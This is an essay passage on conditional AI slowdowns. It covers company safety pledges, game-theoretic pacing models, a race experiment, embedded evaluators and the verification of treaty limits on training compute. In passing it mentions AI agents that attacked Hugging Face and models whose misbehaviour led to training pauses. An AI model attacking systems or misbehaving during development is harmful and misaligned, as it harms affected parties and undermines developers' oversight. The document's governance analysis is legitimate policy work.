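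A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do starts at full speed and becomes more careful when they do, so caution can spread. But if every company waits for another to slow first, none will. Carelessness can spread instead when companies start out careful but reserve the right to relax if a rival does. The threat to relax can, however, keep rivals careful, provided they would lose by carrying on without restraint.

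The two promises also differ when nobody can tell what the rivals are doing. A company that promised to slow down only on good evidence of others' restraint continues at full speed, whereas one that promised to relax only on good evidence of others' carelessness stays careful. Because laboratories are secretive, what a company does by default may matter more than any other part of its promise.

When a company has several rivals, it also matters whether one careless rival is enough to change what the company does. Suppose each of five rivals has a 90% chance of being careful, independently of the others. The chance that all five are careful is about 59%. A company that slows only if all of them are careful would therefore slow about 59% of the time, and a company that may relax if any of them is careless could do so the other 41% of the time.

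### OpenAI's two clauses

OpenAI has made both kinds of promise. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details worked out case by case.

OpenAI's clause is one of the few company commitments with a trigger that includes a probability and a date. But OpenAI named no one to decide which projects count as value-aligned, and it was still competing hard with Anthropic in late 2026, when Anthropic was ahead in revenue and on at least one index of model quality. The clause would also end a race only if the company in front were trustworthy, while people who object to restraint are worried about a careless leader.

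OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

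That last condition stops two companies with this clause from taking turns undercutting each other, because each must keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. But both could lower their safeguards nearly to the level of a third company that had never promised anything, so the least careful developer would set the floor for everyone. The trigger is at least fairly easy to check, since a release is public, and OpenAI keeps its safeguards if it is unsure.

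### Anthropic's pause pledge and its replacement

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The pledge had an escape clause, which later versions broadened, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent. From the second version on, it was enough for a rival to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards.

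Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of its other commitments, such as protection against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

In version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

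1. **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

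Third, if a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These promises don't cover the case where rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless or hard to read. Slowing down might then cede the lead to someone worse, so Anthropic has promised to delay only where that objection to restraint doesn't apply. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. A revision in April 2026 added that it may pause in other circumstances too, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but rivals can't rely on that.

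| Promise | What has to be true of rivals | What the company then does | If it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful project is close to building artificial general intelligence first | Stops competing and helps | Keeps competing |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Keeps its safeguards |
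| Anthropic's policy, 2024 | One passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards | Keeps its safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026, when ahead | None will soon have a highly capable model | Delays until it can show that risk is contained, or until its lead has gone | Makes no promise to delay |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026, among careful rivals | All with such models can show that risk is contained | Delays until it is at least as safe as they are | Makes no promise to delay |

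The last column shows what changed in 2026. When Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, it is now free to go on, whereas before it remained bound by its safeguards.

Anthropic also judges its own risk assessments. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide whether an assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve it. In July Anthropic changed the threshold as well, specifying that it would not count a model as highly capable if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If Ajeya Cotra is right that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, its promise for when it is clearly ahead now depends entirely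 on whether competitors are close, and OpenAI and Google usually are.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the pledge?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, had defended revisable promises before. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares them to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases in order to learn from it. Because research on AI risk could take decades to mature, he thinks companies should try out vague, poorly justified commitments early, notice what goes wrong, and improve them. He thinks critics should look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed.

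Anthropic has done well by the first of those measures, with four revisions between April and July 2026. But a promise to pause, unlike a product, is valuable to rivals and the public because the company keeps it even when that is expensive. If the company can revise the promise at any time, it can do so when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic needs only its board's approval, after consulting the Trust, and may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

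In 2026 Karnofsky gave more specific reasons, which Williams and Freund summarize. Putting the existing safeguards in place took great effort, and the highest level of security against theft isn't currently possible. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force a pause. This is a good argument, because a pledge that discourages a company from recognizing danger can make the company less safe than having no pledge.

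Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, but later came to support it. They saw three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and honoured it, falling behind if others didn't pause. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. It could also have dropped the pledge, explained why, and published more about its risks. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They also value the regular risk reports and public list of safety goals that Anthropic added in exchange, although it largely assesses its own work on both.

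Their remaining worries are serious, though. A pause by a leading company would have been a costly signal that the danger was real, and might have moved governments to act. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then justifying the model's release anyway won't have that effect. Eleven other companies had modelled frameworks on Anthropic's or adopted similar ones, and some may now weaken theirs without publishing anything extra in return. Some people also felt misled, because Anthropic had let them believe the original pledge was binding.

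Williams and Freund also thought that if Anthropic says only collective action can work, it should press hard for regulation. In the meantime, they thought, it could have made easy unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Anthropic has since partly done both, as its actions in November 2026 show. But Karnofsky had argued that sufficient regulation looked unlikely, and if he is right, companies will restrain themselves only as far as it suits them.

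### When two firms would hold back without a law

How much a firm holds back depends on how dangerous racing is and on what it expects its rival to do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh analyze this for two profit-seeking firms.

Each of the two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, which represents what researchers know how to make safe, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The hazard may grow as the frontier gets further ahead of the threshold. Even during a pause, existing systems stay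 dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is the larger. The results turn on two limits:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.3 and g is 0.5, with time in years. If a firm races for a year while its rival stands still, its profits rise by about 49%. If both race, each firm's profits rise by about 11%. The limits are 0.05 and 0.20. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the outcomes are as follows.

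| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster within a year | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Below about 5% | Racing only |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | About 5% to 18% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.20 | Above about 18% | Pacing, but not constant racing by both |

In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. The lower limit on the hazard is the extra profit growth that each firm gets if both race instead of pacing, which means keeping level with safety. If the hazard is below this limit, both firms do better when both race than when both pace. Either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, so pacing can't last.

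The upper limit is the growth that a leader gives up by keeping level with safety while its rival races. When the hazard is higher than that, even a short spell of safety is worth the cost, and a leader would hold back for a while against a rival that never will. It has to be the leader, because a follower that slows down doesn't move the frontier. (The result rules out constant racing by both firms, not every other reckless pattern.)

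Between the limits, both firms would be better off pacing, yet each will race if it expects the other to. This range of risks has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is wider the more a rival's progress hurts. A believable conditional promise is most useful here. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which a leader slows until its rival draws level. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume, the slowdown costs the leader about 1.5% of its expected profits. If the rival stops racing once it has caught up, the slowdown leads to lasting safety.

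In this equilibrium the leader loses its lead but is not overtaken. The follower races until it is level, and then both advance only as fast as progress on safety allows, because the follower has as much to fear from passing the threshold as the leader had. In the model, whether a rival that catches up will keep going depends on the hazard and on what the rival expects, whereas people who object to restraint usually assume that it will.

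The firms can also sustain pacing with a threat. Each keeps its AI development level with its safety work as long as the other does, and races forever once either stops. This is "I relax if you relax" from a safe starting point, and here it protects both firms. It would work less well if the firms had poor evidence of each other's behavior, since one false alarm would start a permanent race.

If the frontier is already far beyond the safety threshold when the firms are level, both prefer to race, because waiting for safety would take too long and expose them to too much danger in the meantime. Voluntary pacing therefore has to begin before capabilities get far beyond the threshold. Faster safety research helps because firms then give up less by waiting. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example above, both limits fall by half.

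The model has only two firms, and they agree about the hazard, whereas real companies disagree about it. In the example, a chief executive who puts the hazard at 0.02 a year has no reason to pace, even if everyone else puts it at 0.15. Safety in the model also advances on its own, whatever the firms spend on it.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

So far each firm has seen what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, until its developer deploys it. A firm can now race in secret for that long before its rival reacts, and by then it has a lead it can keep. A longer delay makes racing in secret more tempting.

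With the numbers above and profits discounted at 15% a year, their formulas show that pacing survives a delay of up to about eight months if the hazard is 0.06 a year and 40 months if it is 0.10. At 0.20 or more, pacing survives any delay, because cheating is too dangerous to be worth it. Below 0.05, it doesn't survive at all. ChinaTalk allows two months for the models that American companies keep unreleased, and a delay that long would prevent pacing in this example only if the hazard were barely above 0.05.

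This version of the model probably understates the harm of secrecy, because in it a hidden capability poses no danger until its developer deploys it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. Still, Fudenberg and Koh conclude that placing outside evaluators inside each company would shorten the delay, and this doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Firms could then sustain pacing at levels of risk where they otherwise couldn't.

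### What people did in a simulated race

Models assume that firms calculate their best move, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 online participants play a two-player race. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 2 to 2.4 units immediately each round, compared with 0.6 to 1 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units.

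The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 30% chance of a setback.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People did not play Unsafe significantly less when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The paper's title refers to findings from later, exploratory analysis.

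Of these findings, imitation has the strongest support. A player who had just played Safe and was level with their opponent had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The effect was clear in both of the fullest statistical models (p = 0.001 and 0.002). The evidence that players who fell behind were more likely to play Unsafe is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, a player's odds of playing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead, but this was significant in only one of the two models (p = 0.048 and 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, the effect disappeared or reversed.

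The experiment gives some reason to expect carelessness to spread between companies, but only a hint that followers are more reckless than leaders. It is less like real AI development than Fudenberg and Koh's model in one important way, because a setback hit only the player who caused it. Two Unsafe players also earned about twice as much per round as two Safe ones, so players had little reason to cooperate in being careful. They also couldn't make agreements, and they weren't randomly assigned to be ahead or behind.

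Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated players who copy their opponent's last move. If two copiers both start with the same move, Safe or Unsafe, they keep repeating it. Starting Safe was the better strategy only when the maximum risk was 90%, while starting Unsafe was better at 10% and 60%. A company that waits to see what others do is in the same position as these copiers, so some company has to act safely first.

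### From the employees' letter to the White House Accord

In their letter of July 2026, the employees addressed their request to the American government and did not ask any company to make that move. They specified no trigger or speed, but the letter showed executives that many of their own staff would support restraint.

Amodei's September plan had three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so they could check whether it followed its stated practices. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

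OpenAI quickly made a matching pledge on evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases without slowing development, and rivals would have to wait longer to see what a company has.

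Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so a company could comply fully while still racing. It is useful for conditional restraint because it might produce the evidence about rivals that any later limit would need, and because it includes xAI and Meta, two companies with poor safety grades.

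### The antitrust obstacle

Companies need more than evidence to agree to slow down. The legal difficulty Amodei mentioned is probably antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal among the leading companies to hold back their products could look like a cartel. Good motives may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding among its members, although the society argued that price competition would endanger public safety.

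A company that slows down on its own, or in response to what it can see rivals doing, has made no agreement and so faces less antitrust risk. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model falls into this category, since the firms never have to talk. A public offer to slow down if a named rival does is riskier, because regulators may treat it as an invitation to collude. Common safety standards are usually easier to defend than a shared limit on speed.

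A law that set the same limit for every company would remove the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on one themselves. But it is reasonable to be suspicious of such a law too, since established companies may use safety rules to keep competitors out.

### What companies had done by December 2026

The use of embedded evaluators has progressed furthest. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had company laptops, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information, or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

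These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR is the only evaluator with such broad access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish. As of mid-October, OpenAI had not yet carried out its matching pledge.

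Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But unlike a bank, Anthropic chooses its own inspectors. Another critic of the arrangement, thezvi, welcomes the evaluators in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but concludes that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

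Conditional restraint is also hampered by uneven information about how fast rivals are moving. An evaluator at Anthropic can tell OpenAI something about Anthropic's pace, as METR did when it found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic learns much less about the pace of OpenAI and the others until they have evaluators with the same freedom to publish.

Actual slowdowns have been short, and each company has acted on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer and autumn after their models misbehaved. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, and the delay is at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident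 had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standard of safety and security it required before starting. More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, on top of dozens who had already moved, and the company has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

Six weeks is a large part of a typical company's lead, which is often only about two months. Anthropic should lose less than six weeks of progress, because it is continuing its smaller research projects. Amodei also said that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The delay thus has a stated purpose and a rough end date, but it isn't conditional on what rivals do, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. A few hours after the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg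 Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, rather than a matching delay.

Amodei now wants a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Anthropic hasn't said what evidence would change its mind, so this is not an unconditional promise. thezvi doubts that the company would notice the danger in time. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, since the answer would show whether rivals are really the obstacle.

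The most concrete part is the proposed speed limit, under which companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead over its nearest American rival, but if all of them had to wait, their order would probably change little. Representative Greg Casar thinks the limit is far too weak and, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Thezvi, who supports requiring risk assessments, worries that a company such as xAI or Meta could write reports that satisfy the law without being any more careful. A fixed waiting period would be harder to evade that way, provided that someone inside each company could see when it began.

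## Conditional restraint between states

A legislature can limit how fast every company in its country develops AI, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. If they make their slowdowns conditional, each has to check what the other is doing and respond if the other presses ahead. In the least demanding arrangement, a country slows down alone, without requiring anything of its rival, and returns to full speed if its lead shrinks too much. The two countries could also slow down together in matched steps, or sign a limit on training that each can verify.

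Under any of these arrangements, a country loses some of its lead before its response takes effect. The loss is

r(D + R)

where r is the lead lost per month, D is the number of months before the country notices that its rival is pressing ahead, and R is the number of months it then needs to return to full speed.

Suppose a country with a seven-month lead slows down while its rival continues at full speed. The country takes three months to notice and two more to return to full speed. If it had stopped completely, the rival would gain five months and the lead would fall to two. If it had slowed to half speed, the lead would fall only to 4.5 months. These figures assume that the rival doesn't depend on copying the leader and that the leader stays slow until the restart is complete, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

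### Slowing alone with a tripwire

A country that slows down alone has to track how good its rival's best models are. The rival has made no promise it could break, but it can still hide its progress. The leader decides in advance how many months of lead it must keep, and speeds up again if its lead falls below that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that its estimates strengthen the case for America regulating AI without an agreement with China.

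The tripwire has to be higher than the smallest lead the country will accept, because the lead keeps shrinking during the delay and the restart. The table shows where to put it if the country starts seven months ahead and wants to keep a two-month lead.

| Leader's speed | Lead lost in the five months before full speed returns | Tripwire | Time until the lead reaches the tripwire |
|---|---|---|---|
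| Three-quarter speed | 1.25 months | 3.25 months | 15 months |
| Half speed | 2.5 months | 4.5 months | 5 months |
| Complete stop | 5 months | 7 months | None |

The country can't stop completely on these terms, because it would reach its tripwire on the first day. It could stop only if it noticed its rival's progress sooner, restarted faster or accepted a smaller reserve.

A government that relies on public releases would realistically face a three-month delay in measuring the American lead. Moonshot's major models come out roughly six months apart, so on an average day its latest one is three months old. Releases by other Chinese laboratories shorten the delay, but it would grow if Chinese laboratories began keeping their best models secret. The government also has to decide in advance which measure of the lead to use. Recent estimates range from about four months to ten, and the lowest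 would set off a 4.5-month tripwire before the slowdown began.

### Slowing in matched steps

Two countries could both slow AI development to three-quarter speed, check each other's compliance for a few months, and then drop to half speed. Each would need to know how fast the other was working, not just how good its released models were. Test scores reveal extra work only after it has produced a better model, but electricity records, chip counts and inspectors inside laboratories could reveal it sooner.

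Early steps put little of the lead at risk. If the rival stays at full speed for the five months in the example, the leader loses 1.25 months of its lead during the first step, or 2.5 months during the second. But a rival that plans to cheat gains most by complying at first and cheating once the leader has slowed the most. A rival's compliance at three-quarter speed is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if both sides had stopped.

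If America and China both comply with a matched slowdown, America's lead doesn't shrink. When both run at half speed, a follower seven months behind needs 14 months to reach the leader's present level. This assumes that both slow by the same proportion. Under a shared compute ceiling, America would give up far more than China and the gap would close. The two governments would have to agree on what "matched" means before taking the first step.

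### A verified limit on training

A treaty could forbid training runs above a certain size. Each side would then have to know where nearly all the advanced chips were and how they were being used. Inspectors in a monitored data centre might notice a forbidden run within days, but a hidden data centre could operate for months.

A secret project would probably be slower than an open one because it would have fewer chips. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures roughly imply, a project with a quarter of the usual chips would run at half speed. In the example, it would gain 2.5 months on a leader that had stopped, instead of five. Since the leader would need two months to restart, the project would have to stay hidden for a year to close the seven-month lead.

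That reserve exists only if the treaty freezes each country at its own level. If the treaty instead sets a common ceiling, the follower can legally catch up, and the leader has no lead left when cheating begins. The same secret project would then put the cheating country 2.5 months ahead.

*AI breakout time*, an essay posted on LessWrong in September 2026, proposes setting limits on AI development according to how long it takes to detect violations. It draws on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. An AI treaty would keep every developer two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, such as full recursive self-improvement, so that governments would still have at least a year if the estimate was wrong. Each AI model speeds up work on the next, so a limit set just below the danger point would give little warning.

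By the essay's guess, full recursive self-improvement is only one to two years away, so its treaty would have to reverse some of the progress companies have already made. It suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, among others. But it puts the best open-weight models only six to eight months behind the frontier, and nobody can recall those. Destroying the weights would therefore increase the warning time to about 18 to 32 months, and only limits on chips could add more. Governments are unlikely to destroy their companies' best models, but they could still base a limit on how long they need to catch a violation.

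Some strategists would instead rely on deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. But it is doubtful that a state could find a secret project in time and disable it without starting a war.

### Finding the chips

What goes into a model is easier to verify than what the model can do. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that a pause fails because nobody can verify frontier capability. This is a good objection to a treaty that forbids particular abilities, but it doesn't apply directly to a limit on training, because inspectors would check chips and training runs.

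Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and ensuring that monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden. They think governments could solve the first and last technically, though they leave out the legal and political obstacles.

New chips are easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. ASML builds about 60 of these machines a year and sells them for $200 million to $400 million each, according to *AI breakout time*. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could stop production at any factory they couldn't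 track. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a new way of making chips without huge factories would undermine this tracking, but considers such a method speculative.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but has located facilities containing only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

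How easily a computing cluster can be detected depends mainly on its size. A facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One automated system for classifying satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

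Whether such a cluster matters depends on the treaty's limit on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, would forbid runs above 10²⁴ operations. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit if every H100 did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak.

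| Hidden cluster | To reach 10²⁴ operations | To reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

A high limit is much easier to enforce than a low one, because a cluster small enough to escape satellite detection would need years to break the high limit but only days to break the low one. But a high limit also permits more dangerous models, so negotiators would have to weigh that danger against the risk of undetected violations.

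Developers might also link small clusters together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, but a treaty that limited only the size of each cluster would become less effective as these methods improved.

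Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state could look for more efficient training methods on a small secret cluster, then use what it learned on its large, monitored ones. Inspectors would see a permitted training run but wouldn't know it was producing a much better model than they expected.

### Chips that run models but can't train them

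In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models but lack operations that training needs. Manufacturers could also design the chips to run only approved models, for example by building a model's weights into the chip itself.

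In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause in AI development could last a decade or more. Their first reason is that the chip supply chain is concentrated, so a few governments can control which chips reach the market. As inference-only chips became plentiful, countries would retire older chips that can also train models, leaving less hardware for restarting the race. People could still use existing AI during the pause, so countries would keep its economic benefits. Approved scientific projects could still use training-capable chips under international supervision.

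Their other main reason is that cheating would have to be on a large scale to matter. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. To go well beyond it, a country that cheated would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else. Both countries would know that cheating could end the agreement and restart the race, so a short-term gain might leave them worse off later.

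The proposal has to deal with the training-capable chips that countries already own. Fithian thinks tax and sales records would help find these chips, since they are expensive business equipment, but he says the tools for verifying what the chips do are still under development. He also says that OpenAI has more hardware than all of China. If he is right, China has at least as much reason as America to worry about uncounted chips.

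Gains in training efficiency are the biggest threat to a ten-year pause. If a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips today and efficiency triples each year, the same model would need about 11,000 chips after two years and 1,200 after four, well below what satellites reliably detect. For the model to still need more than 10,000 chips after a decade, efficiency could improve by no more than about 26% a year.

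A pause might slow these gains that much, because researchers test new methods by training models. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan thinks about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If a pause stopped that 90% and the rest continued, the forbidden model would still need about 33,000 chips after ten years. But if researchers could make most of the discoveries on secret clusters, the pause would become unenforceable within a few years. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that its length depends on efficiency. In the version of their article published by Mint, they also concede that Washington and Beijing may lack patience, and that companies with approved models could become monopolies unless governments regulate them.

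### Plan A

In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down together. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a third-party summary, AI continues to advance quickly under supervision in the early 2030s, then development pauses in the mid-2030s, when models match human geniuses, so that researchers can work on alignment.

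The plan is meant to make cheating fail even if neither government trusts the other. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and laboratories would have to publish basic facts about their training runs. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that either country could eventually halt the chips in these data centres at any time. Each side's newest computers would also be on territory the other could reach, so a country that broke the deal would put its best hardware at risk. Laboratories would disclose almost everything except their models' weights, so a breakthrough would be harder to hide. The scenario also considers a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam and explains why it would probably fail.

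According to the summary, the plan would track 98.5% of chips. The untracked 1.5% would be about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million, more than enough to train a frontier model if one party had them all. For China alone, 1.5% of ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is 42,000, within the range a determined state might hide. Such a cluster would be far smaller than the open projects it competed with, so the plan could tolerate it for a while. But the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and the plan assumes that countries can't build up large amounts of untraceable compute for about ten years. The two governments would therefore have to begin well before they needed the pause.

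One commenter on the plan pointed out that if both governments discovered how to build superintelligence on modest hardware, each could run it in secret. Some critics therefore want to forbid researchers to share such discoveries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worries that a ban would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to stricter limits if there is enough political support. The plan already includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, but they can't detect every new idea.

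Other objections concern the bargain itself. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds that the plan has a lot of detail on making compute visible but no procedures for the two governments to reach decisions, such as when models are safe enough to raise the limit. Good inspections can show that both sides are complying, but they don't give either side a reason to agree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that kept a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

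### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union once stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years without a treaty or inspectors. In August 1958, a conference of experts in Geneva concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most nuclear explosions above about five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban were due to begin. The Soviet Union tested twice more, on November 1 and 3, and then stopped too.

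The promises not to test nuclear weapons were conditional and became looser over time. In August 1959, the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. That December, Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume from the new year but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on September 1. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history on October 30.

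The Soviet tests were easy to detect, so D was close to zero. R was longer. The United States resumed underground tests on September 15, but it didn't begin another series in the atmosphere until April 25, 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. Khrushchev had told his scientists in July 1961 to prepare, which gave them a further head start. A country that pauses AI training would also be slow to resume if its engineers moved to other work and its chips went to customers. It could shorten R by keeping a team and a data centre ready, but its rival might mistake that for preparing to cheat.

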